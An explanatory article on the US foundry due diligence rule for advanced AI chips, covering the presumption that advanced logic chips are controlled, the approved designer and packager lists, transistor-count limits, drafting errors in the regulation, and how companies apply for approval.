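# Approved chip designers and packagers in US export controls

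## How advanced chips are made and why the United States controls them

Approved chip designers and approved packagers are companies that the United States lists in its export rules because it trusts them to report truthfully what a chip can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published both lists in January 2025. They are supplements to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of commercial and dual-use goods. One list has 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and the Taiwanese company MediaTek. The other has 24 companies that package or test chips, including Amkor, ASE and Samsung.

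A foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, may be unable to tell whether an order is for a chip powerful enough to need a US license. The customer can tell, but may have a reason to lie. To address this problem, the Bureau of Industry and Security set up lists of approved chip designers and packagers in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually known as the foundry due diligence rule. The rule presumes that any advanced logic chip leaving a foundry or packager is a controlled AI chip, and a statement from a listed company is one way to overcome that presumption.

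On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China, mainly for military reasons. The agency argued that AI models running on such chips could help design weapons of mass destruction and make military planning faster and more accurate. It later cited a US intelligence assessment that China might export its AI surveillance systems. A year after the first rule, BIS redrew the limits because it had learned that some chips just outside them could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted chips. In December 2024, it added controls on the special memory that AI chips use.

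All of these rules depend on what a chip can do. This is easy to establish for a finished product with a datasheet, but much harder at the factory where the chip is fabricated.

### From design to finished package

Nvidia, like most of the large AI chip designers, has no chip factory. Its engineers decide what the chip will compute and how fast, turn the circuit into a layout, and send the layout to a foundry as a computer file, usually in GDS format (the EAR refer to "the GDS file"). The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

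The foundry builds the circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by repeatedly printing patterns (photolithography), removing material (etching) and adding material (deposition). One wafer carries many copies of the same circuit, and each copy is called a die once it is cut out. A generation of the manufacturing process is called a node. Nodes are named in nanometers. The number no longer matches any single dimension of the transistor, but a smaller node fits more transistors into each square millimeter.

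The foundry due diligence rule counts any logic chip at the 16/14 nanometer node or below, as a 2016 industry roadmap defines that node, as an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit". The term also covers any logic chip with non-planar transistors, whose channels stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. The category includes the main processors of recent phones and laptops as well as AI accelerators.

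A bare die can't be used until a packager mounts it on a base, adds external electrical connections, seals it and tests it. Companies that do this for others are called OSATs, short for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test. Some foundries also package chips themselves, and TSMC is on the list of approved packagers. Packaging used to be a routine last step, but it now determines much of an AI chip's performance. One package can join several logic dies so that they work as a single chip, and it can place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to them. HBM is a stack of memory dies with far faster connections than ordinary memory. AI chips need it because a large model has to move huge amounts of data in and out of memory for every answer.

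Each company along this chain sees something different:

- The designer knows the chip's intended performance from the start.
- The foundry knows the node for certain, since it runs the process, and it knows the area of the die. It also holds the layout file, but BIS understands that contracts could forbid a foundry to analyze confidential material of that kind. Even with permission, performance is hard to work out from a layout.
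- The packager knows how many dies go into the package and whether HBM sits beside them. It has no particular reason to know what the dies compute.

If the customer picks an outside packager, the foundry may never see the finished product at all.

### The limits in 3A090.a

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts goods by entries in the Commerce Control List, each with an export control classification number. The most powerful AI chips fall under entry 3A090.a, which is defined by two quantities. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the entry its present form, replacing a four-part test with simpler paragraphs.

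Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 300 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers therefore has a TPP of 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800, as does a chip that performs 150 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting values, not counting speed-ups from skipping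 zeros in the data.

The other quantity relates that performance to the size of the chip:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The applicable area covers every logic die in the chip whose process uses non-planar transistors. As the Bureau of Industry and Security set them out in January 2025, the limits are these:

| Entry | Covers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | The most powerful AI chips | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more |
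| 3A090.b | The tier below | TPP from 2,400 to under 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | HBM as a separate product | Memory bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of the package or stack |

The density test covers chips that are small but efficient, because a buyer could otherwise make up for the lower performance of each chip by buying more of them. A data center chip with a TPP of 2,400, half the main limit, still falls under 3A090.a if its logic dies cover about 405 square millimeters or less. Neither .a nor .b covers chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers and have a TPP below 4,800, a group that includes many consumer graphics cards.

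Two features of these definitions cause problems for a foundry. First, TPP is calculated for the whole chip, so packaging can change whether a chip is controlled. A die with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 600 square millimeters has a density of 5, and it falls short of 3A090.a on both tests. Two of the same dies in one package have a TPP of 6,000, which is well over the threshold. Second, the regulation takes the rate of operations to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its own literature. This is a sensible shortcut when the designer is honest, but it lets a dishonest designer understate the figure that determines whether its chip is controlled.

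### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

A die that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in Asia may never enter the United States, but it still comes under the EAR through a foreign direct product rule. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), such rules cover a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. In practice, a single important American machine on the production line can be enough.

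The version for AI chips is in section 734.9(h) of the EAR. Its text in the *AI Diffusion Rule*, a January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that required licenses for AI chips worldwide, lists 27 control-list entries for technology and software in electronics, computing and telecommunications. A foreign-made chip produced using technology or software from any of these entries is under US jurisdiction if it meets the 3A090 limits and the seller has "knowledge" that it is going to a destination within the rule's scope, which since then has meant anywhere in the world. Knowledge in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a foundry cannot protect itself by not asking where its chips are going. BIS considers it extremely challenging to make a chip above its original thresholds without US technology, software and tools. If that is right, the rule covers almost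 every foundry able to make such chips.

A shipment subject to the EAR does not always need a license, which is the government's permission for a specific transaction. Whether it does depends on the item, the destination and the parties. A license can be required for an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country. Applicants can expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while an application reviewed case by case may be approved or refused. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved some chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions. The change covers commercially available chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. Those chips remain far above the 3A090.a limit and still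 need a license.

The EAR sort destinations into Country Groups, and one country can belong to several. Groups A:1 and A:5 consist mostly of allies, many of them members of international export control arrangements. Taiwan is in neither, so the foundry due diligence rule names it separately in provisions that treat it like the countries in those groups. The D groups cover countries of concern: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for US arms embargoes. China is in D:5 and, for export control purposes, includes Hong Kong. The chip rules name Macau separately.

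The United States has repeatedly changed which destinations require a license for 3A090.a chips. The list began with China in 2022 and grew to all of country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 in 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule then extended it to the whole world, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule restores the license requirement for the three D groups and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for customers that have a US headquarters or parent. It also keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

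Since November 2023, the license requirement has depended on where a company is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) describes BIS guidance that the requirement applies to companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau even when they operate elsewhere. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Europe needs a license just as its parent does. A foundry therefore has to know who is behind its customer as well as what the chip can do, and a customer trying to evade the controls can lie about either.

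### Red Flag 19 and the Huawei dies

BIS had anticipated part of this problem. Its October 2023 rule added 13 Chinese entities involved in AI chips to the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that need a license for goods others can buy freely. The rule also gave foundries a set of warning signs. Under the most concrete, Red Flag 19, a foundry was to treat any product that would contain both more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as highly likely to need a license, whatever the customer claimed about its performance. A red flag requires the seller to look into the end use, end user and destination, but does not itself ban the sale. A seller who cannot resolve the doubt should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license.

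A large evasion came to light a year later, in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC had stopped supplying it in 2020. Reuters then reported that TSMC had halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in the Huawei processor. Sophgo denied ever having a business relationship with Huawei. The Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, the same month it issued the foundry due diligence rule. Screening customers by name would have caught an order from Huawei, but if the reports are right, it missed this one because the order came in under another company's name.

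In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained why it no longer thought the red flags were sufficient. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can meet the 3A090 limits, so a foundry with an order below that number had no guidance on whether to believe its customer. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and hire a separate packager to build it into something over the performance limit. Even doing the packaging in-house would not fully protect a foundry, given the contracts and the difficulty of reading a design file. The bureau also said it had seen persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

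These are the agency's own assessments, which it attributes to press reports, industry comments and government information without describing the underlying cases. The point about the threshold barely depends on them, because neither TPP nor performance density includes a transistor count. A 50-billion-transistor threshold can therefore only be a rough proxy for the legal limit, and once it is published, an evader knows exactly what count to stay below.

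BIS still uses proxies, but ones that a factory can check for itself. The foundry knows the node immediately, and the foundry and packager can together establish the transistor count of the finished package. The drawback is that these proxies are broad, because a phone processor and an AI accelerator can be made on the same production line at the same node. BIS acknowledged that its new starting point could catch a substantial number of low-risk transactions, so it created the lists of approved companies to let most of that trade continue without a license.

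## The presumption that an advanced chip is controlled, and how to overcome it

The new presumption is in Note 1 to entry 3A090.a of the Commerce Control List. A foundry or packager that wants to export, reexport or transfer an applicable advanced logic chip must presume that it is a 3A090.a chip "designed or marketed for datacenters". The law firm Covington, in *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), calls this a rebuttable presumption, meaning it holds until the company has evidence of a kind the rule accepts. Without such evidence, the company must treat the chip like one of Nvidia's data center processors.

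In January 2025, BIS accepted three kinds of evidence: performance figures from an approved or authorized designer, a transistor count from a foundry that does its own packaging, and a transistor count from an approved packager. In November 2026, it narrowed the two transistor-count routes for some designers.

### Which chips and which companies

The presumption depends on how a foundry makes a logic chip (the node and the type of transistor), regardless of what the chip can do. It doesn't cover memory chips or logic chips made on older processes with flat transistors.

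The wording about data centers also affects chips for phones and game consoles. Such a chip normally stays outside 3A090.a as long as its TPP is below 4,800. Above that figure, exporters may still be able to use a license exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers. A foundry that cannot overcome the presumption loses both options, even if the chip is obviously meant for a phone.

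Only foundries and packagers have to make this presumption. A distributor or phone maker that later ships the same chip classifies it by its actual performance.

For a short time, this put foundries under a stricter rule than other exporters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had originally published a table of license requirements that mistakenly applied the worldwide requirement to everything in the entry except 3A090.a. When BIS corrected the table in February 2025, it explained that chips under Note 1 had needed a license for every destination since 31 January, while other 3A090.a chips still needed one only for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. A foundry shipping a phone processor to Germany therefore had to get a license or overcome the presumption, while a distributor could still send an AI accelerator there without a license.

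The presumption also affects whether US law applies. The foreign direct product rule for AI chips depends on the 3A090 limits, and a foundry often can't check a chip against them. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added a note to the rule directing foundries and packagers to the presumption. A foreign foundry that cannot overcome the presumption has to assume that its chip is subject to US jurisdiction and needs a license.

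### Performance figures from the designer

Paragraph a of Note 1 covers chips from approved and authorized designers. BIS lists the approved designers in supplement no. 6 to part 740 of the EAR. Authorized designers are companies not on that list that have headquarters in Taiwan or an allied country and agree to certain reports. BIS has made this status temporary. For chips from either kind of designer, the foundry or packager can overcome the presumption with "a datasheet or other attestation" (formal statement) from the designer that gives the chip's TPP and performance density and shows that the chip is not in 3A090.a.

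Under the regulatory text, a designer's status makes its figures acceptable, but the figures are still required. One passage in the explanation that BIS published with the rule instead describes the status as sufficient by itself. Supplying the figures should rarely be a heavy burden for an established designer, since an ordinary product datasheet will do if it contains both figures or enough information to state them.

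This route has no transistor limit, so a large laptop processor from an approved designer can leave the foundry without a license even if its transistor count is several times what BIS would accept from a foundry or packager. A processor can have a great many transistors and still do little of the arithmetic that TPP measures, because designers also use transistors for cache memory, graphics, video and network connections.

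BIS seems to have expected most trade to take this route. It said that designers in allied countries and Taiwan bring in the vast majority of foundries' revenue. It also estimated that the entire January 2025 rule would add only 375 license applications a year, which is few for a presumption that covers nearly every modern processor.

Even if a designer's figures put a chip outside 3A090.a, it may still fall in 3A090.b, the tier below, which has its own license requirement for many countries in the D groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects foundries to keep up their technical and customer checks on approved and authorized designers.

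### Counting the transistors in a package

If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, its own performance figures cannot overcome the presumption. The foundry then needs a transistor count. BIS defined a way to estimate one without knowing what the circuit does:

approximated transistor count of a die = transistor density of the process node × area of the die

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimeter, and the area is in square millimeters. To get the "aggregated approximated transistor count", the company adds up the results for every applicable advanced logic die in the final package. The total excludes memory dies, including those in an HBM stack, and logic dies from older planar processes.

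A hypothetical die measures 250 square millimeters and is made with a process that fits 100 million transistors into each square millimeter. Its approximated transistor count is 250 × 100 million, or 25 billion. If a packager puts two of these dies into one package, the aggregated count is 50 billion.

This method deliberately errs on the high side. Real designs seldom fill a die at the highest density the process allows, and BIS warns that the result may be "significantly higher than the true transistor count". If the estimate is below the limit, the company can be confident that the true count is too. For borderline cases, BIS allows a second method. The foundry or packager runs standard design verification tools on the layout file to estimate how many transistors, both active and passive, the die actually contains. For a die of 320 square millimeters on the same invented process, the area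 method gives 32 billion transistors, but the layout might show only 24 billion.

The second method requires the layout file, but a contract may bar the foundry from using it, and an outside packager may not have it. The area method requires much less information. Anyone holding the die can measure it, and the foundry can tell the packager which node it used.

### The limits of 30, 35 and 40 billion

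A package passes if its aggregated transistor count is below 30 billion, with or without HBM. Packages without HBM get a higher limit in later years, presumably because ordinary processors gain transistors with each new node. The limit depends on when the company completes the export, reexport or transfer, so a chip ordered in 2026 and shipped in 2027 comes under the 2027 limit.

| Shipment completed in | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
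|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | No higher limit given |
| 2029 or later | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

The gap in 2028 looks like a drafting mistake. The regulation sets a limit of 35 billion transistors for shipments "completed in 2027" and 40 billion for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter". BIS used the same words in its explanation of the rule and reprinted them in the February 2025 correction. On a literal reading, only the general limit of 30 billion applies in 2028. A package with 33 billion transistors and no HBM would fail in 2026, pass in 2027, fail again in 2028 and pass from 2029. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to last through 2028, but a foundry relying on that guess would be taking a legal risk.

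Lawyers have also disagreed with the most natural reading of how the conditions fit together. The law firm WSGR reads the rule as requiring the foundry to attest to two facts, the first being that the package either has fewer than 30 billion transistors or contains no HBM. The only condition left in the text to be the second fact is the 35 or 40 billion transistor limit, which is not defined for 2025 or 2026. If WSGR's grouping were right, no package could have qualified in those two years.

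The lettering in the regulation supports a simpler reading, in which a package qualifies if it either (a) has a transistor count below 30 billion or (b) has no HBM and a count below the higher limit for the year. Under this reading, packages could use the route from the first day. It also explains why BIS relaxed the limit only for packages without HBM, which most AI chips need.

### Who may give the count

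Under paragraph b of Note 1, BIS accepts the count from a foundry that packages the die itself outside Macau and country group D:5. BIS reasons that such a foundry knows what is in the finished package and doesn't have to rely on its customer's account. Paragraph b has no separate test for where the foundry is headquartered.

The foundry does not have to be on a list to use this route. BIS created lists of approved designers and packagers but none of approved foundries, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). BIS trusts the foundry because the foundry did the work itself, provided that it did so somewhere the United States considers acceptable.

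Under paragraph c, the count comes from an outside packager that BIS has named in supplement no. 7 to part 740. The limits are the same, but here BIS accepts the statement because the government has vetted the packager individually. Paragraph c therefore has no separate condition on where the plant is located.

Timing is more awkward when the packager is a separate company, because the foundry has to decide whether it needs a license before it sends out the dies, but the limit applies to the final package. The packager therefore has to attest to a package it has not yet assembled, presumably based on the order and the package design. Note 1 prescribes no form for this statement. Once the packager has made it, the statement can overcome the presumption both for the foundry when it sends the dies and for the packager when it later ships the finished chips.

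If the foundry uses an outside packager that is not on the list, it can overcome the presumption only through the designer's figures. Paragraph b doesn't apply because the foundry has not done the packaging, and paragraph c doesn't apply because the packager lacks approval.

### One die through all three routes

The routes can give different results for the 250-square-millimeter die from the earlier example. Suppose one version is a laptop processor with a TPP of 600 and another is an AI accelerator with a TPP of 3,000. Each comes in packages of one or two dies and ships in 2026. "Clears" in the table means that the evidence overcomes the presumption.

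| Package | TPP | Performance density | Transistor count | Honest figures from an approved or authorized designer | Count from a packaging foundry or approved packager |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Laptop processor, one die | 600 | 2.4 | 25 billion | Clears | Clears |
| Laptop processor, two dies | 1,200 | 2.4 | 50 billion | Clears | Fails |
| AI accelerator, one die | 3,000 | 12 | 25 billion | Fails | Clears |
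| AI accelerator, two dies | 6,000 | 12 | 50 billion | Fails | Fails |

The presumption is easy to overcome for the single-die laptop processor. A designer that BIS trusts can supply the datasheet. Otherwise, the foundry can package the chip outside Macau and Country Group D:5 and attest that it has 25 billion transistors, or send the die to an approved packager that attests to the same number.

With two dies, the laptop processor is still far below every performance limit, but its transistor count is too high for paragraphs b and c. Each die has only 25 billion transistors, but BIS counts all the transistors in the final package, which closes the packaging gap in Red Flag 19. An approved or authorized designer can still clear the processor with a datasheet. A designer with neither status cannot, even if everyone involved believes its figures. The foundry must then treat the processor as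 a 3A090.a chip and either find a license exception or apply for a license.

The single-die AI accelerator is the more troubling case. Its TPP is above 1,600 and its performance density is above 5.92, so it meets the second test for 3A090.a, but it has few enough transistors to overcome the presumption by count. The chip still falls under 3A090.a, because the definition has no exception for low transistor counts. A foundry that knows the true figures would therefore still be dealing with a controlled chip.

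The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the three conditions as ways to make a customer's statement about performance more credible. A foundry or packager that uses a transistor count therefore still relies partly on the customer's own figures. The count is supporting evidence for those figures, and BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a package below the limit is an advanced AI chip.

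### A mistake in paragraph d

The last paragraph of Note 1 states the general principle that a foundry or packager may not rely on the word of an end user or another party to the transaction, except through the three routes. It then restates when the presumption applies, but the restatement contains an error.

If no approved designer has supplied figures, paragraph d requires the company to presume that a chip is controlled when the count for its final package is "below 30 billion transistors" or below the higher limits for packages without HBM. Read literally, this reverses paragraphs b and c, under which a low count clears the chip. BIS almost certainly meant "exceeding", the word it used in its explanation of the same provision. Paragraph d also mentions only approved designers, although paragraph a accepts figures from authorized ones as well.

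The February 2025 correction repeated the paragraph without fixing it. Companies can work out the intended meaning by reading Note 1 as a whole, and a reading that made two of its three routes useless would be hard to defend. But BIS introduced the rule to give foundries "objective, bright-line rules", and a paragraph whose meaning has to be inferred falls short of that aim.

### What approval does for chips above the limit

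The lists of approved designers and packagers determine whose statements about whether a chip is below the limit are accepted. Approval does not allow a company to sell chips above the limit to China without a license. Nvidia's H200 is above the limit, so an accurate datasheet cannot overcome the presumption, and the chip needs a license for China even though Nvidia is an approved designer.

Approval does help with some controlled chips going elsewhere. A license exception allows an exporter to ship a controlled item without applying for a license, as long as the transaction meets the exception's conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule had created two that matter to foundries, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* recounts, and the foundry due diligence rule added a condition about the designer to both:

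- **Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)** allowed exports of advanced chips to 18 allies and partners, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The recipient had to be located in one of those places, and its headquarters and ultimate parent had to be in one of them too.
- **Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)** covers shipments to private companies for the development, production or storage of advanced computing items. The recipient cannot be in Macau or a D:5 country, or have its headquarters or ultimate parent there.

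Under the new condition, a 3A090.a chip qualifies for either exception only if an approved or authorized designer designed it. The same applies to certain items under the encryption entries of the control list. BIS did not add the condition for 3A090.b chips or for HBM under 3A090.c, which can qualify for ACM regardless of who designed them.

A designer would want approval even if all its chips are above the limit, because its foundry could then use ACM. Suppose a foundry in Taiwan makes an AI accelerator for an approved designer and wants to send the dies to a private packager in South Korea. The designer's figures confirm that the chip is controlled, so they don't overcome the presumption. The foundry can still send the dies under ACM for production, if it meets the other conditions. If the designer had neither approved nor authorized status, the foundry would need a license for the same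 shipment. BIS made this distinction to prevent dishonest designers from using the exceptions to get around the checks at the foundry.

Neither exception permits exports to China. BIS also treated the two differently when it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster reports that the agency removed several license exceptions but kept ACM.

### Finished computers and earlier exemptions

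The presumption does not apply to items in entries 4A003.z, 4A004.z, 4A005.z and 4A090, which cover computers and related equipment containing advanced chips. Exporters of those products follow the rules for the computer entries. This exclusion appears only in BIS's explanation of the rule, but it is consistent with Note 1, which limits the presumption to chips and to two kinds of company. BIS expected the presumption to matter mainly when a foundry ships a chip to its designer or to a packager.

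The rule also has a savings clause, which preserves some existing exemptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sometimes imposes a license requirement by sending a notice to particular companies. If it had done so and then exempted an item from that requirement during the twelve months before 16 January 2025, the item is also exempt from the new rule's license requirements, unless BIS takes further action. The exemption applies to the item itself, so a foundry does not need a new attestation for a chip that BIS has already cleared in this way. BIS did not name the chips or companies concerned, so readers cannot tell from the rule how much trade the clause protects.

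A second savings clause let chips that were aboard a carrier on 31 January 2025 under an actual order continue under the old rules if they arrived by 3 March.

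## The companies on the two lists and how others apply

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the lists in supplements no. 6 and no. 7 to part 740 of the EAR. They contain only company names, without countries, addresses or subsidiaries. There are 57 entries but 55 companies, because Intel and IBM are on both lists. The table groups the companies by headquarters location.

| Headquarters | Approved designers (33) | Approved packagers (24) |
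|---|---|---|
| United States | AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Analog Devices, Apple, BAE Systems Inc., Block, Boeing, Broadcom, Cerebras, Cisco, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Honeywell, IBM, Intel, L3Harris, Marvell, Meta, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Raytheon, Tesla, Texas Instruments, Western Digital | Amkor, GlobalFoundries, IBM, Intel, QP Technologies |
| Taiwan | MediaTek, Realtek | Ardentec, ASE, Giga Solution, Micro Silicon Electronics, Powertech, Raytek, Sigurd, TSMC, UMC |
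| South Korea | None | Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, Samsung, SFA Semicon, Steco |
| Japan | Mitsubishi Group, Sony | Shinko Electric |
| Germany | Infineon | None |
| Netherlands | NXP | None |
| Finland | Nokia | None |
| Brazil | None | HT Micron |
| Malaysia | None | KESM |
| Thailand | None | Fabrinet |

Twenty-six of the 33 designers are US companies, many of which are not chip companies in the ordinary sense. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft design AI chips for their own data centers. BAE Systems, Boeing, Honeywell, L3Harris and Raytheon are aerospace and defense contractors. Block is a payments company that also designs chips for mining bitcoin. No South Korean company is on the designer list, although Samsung designs processors for its own phones.

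Nine of the approved packagers are Taiwanese and six are South Korean, which reflects where the industry does most of its advanced packaging. BIS does not accept companies headquartered in China, which excludes some of the world's largest packagers, including JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics. Tongfu packages many of AMD's processors, so for those chips a foundry has to rely on AMD's own figures.

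Five of the approved packagers are better known as chip manufacturers: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries and UMC. They don't usually need approval to give a transistor count for dies they both make and package, but approval lets them give one for dies that another foundry made. This matters more now that one package can combine dies from several factories. Intel, for example, has built processors using dies from TSMC.

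Three of the packagers have less obvious home countries. HT Micron is in southern Brazil and has no connection to the US memory maker Micron. It began as a joint venture between a Brazilian group and the South Korean packager Hana Micron, which is not on the list. KESM, which specializes in stress-testing finished chips, has its headquarters in Malaysia, and its largest shareholder is the Singaporean company Sunright. Fabrinet is registered in the Cayman Islands but does most of its manufacturing in Thailand, so the table lists it under Thailand.

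In November 2026, BIS extended the license requirement for AI chips to five more countries, including Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand. The change does not seem to affect the three companies' status as approved packagers. According to Morrison Foerster, the routes that BIS narrowed that month depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located, not on the packager's home country.

The list gives only names, so a foundry can't always tell which companies an entry covers. One entry is "Mitsubishi Group", but the Mitsubishi companies share a name and a history without having a common parent. A foundry with an order from Mitsubishi Electric has to assume that the entry includes it. It is also unclear whether Western Digital's entry covers Sandisk, the flash memory business it spun off in February 2025, a month after the list came out. Sandisk has no entry of its own.

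The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have added or removed any company since January 2025. In June 2025, BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025) listed the same 24 packagers, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740* (2025), a reprint of the regulation, listed the same 33 designers. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved a deadline for designers in April 2026 but changed no names. According to the Korean trade journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, there were still 24 approved packagers in November 2026, six of them South Korean. BIS's summary of that month's amendment announced no change to either list.

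### How BIS chose the first companies

BIS created the application process in the same rule that contained the first lists, so the government picked the first companies itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it first identified packagers that were already working on applicable advanced logic chips and were headquartered outside Macau and D:5. BIS and the other export control agencies then vetted each one, using public sources and other information available to the government. BIS did not explain how it identified candidates for the designer list. It published no findings on individual companies for either list, so outsiders cannot tell which companies it considered and left out.

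BIS published the factors that the agencies weighed for both lists. The agencies considered each company's export licensing history, whether it used chips for appropriate purposes, and any negative information, such as doubts about who owned it. They also considered the location of its headquarters and main operations, its ability to prevent misuse and diversion of computing resources, the volume and nature of its trade in chips, and whether it had a long history of buying advanced chips.

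The last two factors favor large, established companies. That is understandable for a first list, since the government had records on these companies and approving them would cover a lot of trade at once. But BIS said it would apply the same factors to later additions, and a start-up with its first chip design has no purchase history.

The first companies joined the lists without filing the commitments that BIS requires from later applicants, such as consent to on-site reviews. BIS said only that it would contact them after publication to ensure they continued to comply.

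### Who may apply

Any other company has to follow section 748.16 of the EAR. Under that section, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Approved integrated circuit designers list and approved “OSAT” companies list*, an applicant must meet two conditions:

- It must have designed, assembled, tested or packaged chips, or have credible plans to do so.
- Neither its headquarters nor the headquarters of its ultimate parent may be in Macau or a D:5 country.

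BIS reasoned that a company that has never worked on a chip, and has no plans to, can't vouch for a chip's performance. It also reasoned that a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country might come under heavy pressure to give a foundry false information to get restricted chips made.

The second condition depends on who controls the company, so it covers a Chinese group's subsidiary in Europe but not a US company's factory in China, such as Amkor's packaging plant in Shanghai. The condition is narrower than the license requirement for AI chips, which covers countries in D:1 and D:4. A designer in the United Arab Emirates, which is in D:4, may therefore apply, although the committee that reviews the request will take the designer's home country into account.

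Approval has become particularly important for designers headquartered in places such as Singapore. Their location prevents them from becoming authorized designers, but until November 2026 their foundries could use a transistor count instead. According to 이, small and medium-sized designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor-count routes. BIS has now closed those routes to designers in Singapore, so a foundry can overcome the presumption for a Singaporean designer only if that designer is approved.

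The explanation that the Bureau of Industry and Security published with the January 2025 rule suggests a stricter test than the regulation itself. It describes applicants as designers that plan to produce at least one 3A090.a chip, and packagers that plan to handle such chips for an approved designer. Section 748.16, which is the binding text, has no such condition. A company that only designs laptop processors can therefore apply. It has good reason to want approval, though it may never design a chip above the 3A090.a limit.

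### What a request contains

A company applies by emailing a request for an advisory opinion, which is normally BIS's written answer to a question about how the rules apply to a particular case. If a company's application succeeds, however, BIS amends the regulation to add its name to a supplement.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748*, the agency asks for six things:

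1. **Identity.** The company gives every name under which it does business, all of its physical addresses and a contact person. A post office box is not enough. Another company may submit the request on the applicant's behalf, but it must then identify itself in the same way.
2. **Ownership.** The company describes its business, owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any business or corporate ties to governments or military organizations.
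3. **Chips.** It lists the applicable advanced logic chips it expects to design, assemble, test or package, with their classification, performance and intended uses.
4. **Recordkeeping.** It explains how its system will meet the EAR's recordkeeping rules. BIS generally requires companies to keep export records for five years.
5. **Certification.** Someone with the authority to bind the company signs a statement on its letterhead that it will comply with section 748.16.
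6. **Acknowledgement and agreement.** The company acknowledges that using or diverting the chips contrary to the EAR is prohibited. It also agrees to keep records and to let US officials carry out on-site reviews.

The ownership section could help BIS spot orders placed through intermediaries. It covers governments and armed forces without naming any country, so an applicant has to disclose a contract with the Pentagon as well as one with the Chinese military.

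The applicant's certification is a narrow promise to follow section 748.16, which covers applying for and keeping a listing. That section contains no instructions for calculating a chip's performance or counting its transistors, and no separate promise that future datasheets will be accurate. Such a promise may be unnecessary, because a false statement made in connection with an export already violates the EAR.

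One sentence in the acknowledgement makes little sense as written, because the applicant has to acknowledge that chips "to be produced" by the foundry "have been exported" in accordance with the EAR. The drafters probably adapted the sentence from a form for buyers of finished goods.

The requirements had not changed by August 2026, when CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748* reproduced the same text. Part of the burden of applying is hard to judge from official figures. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that its new deadline would lead to 75 more advisory opinion requests, taking 38 hours in total, or about half an hour each. That is close to the standard 29.4 minutes that BIS assumes for any application form. Describing a multinational company's owners, joint ventures and future chips would surely take much longer.

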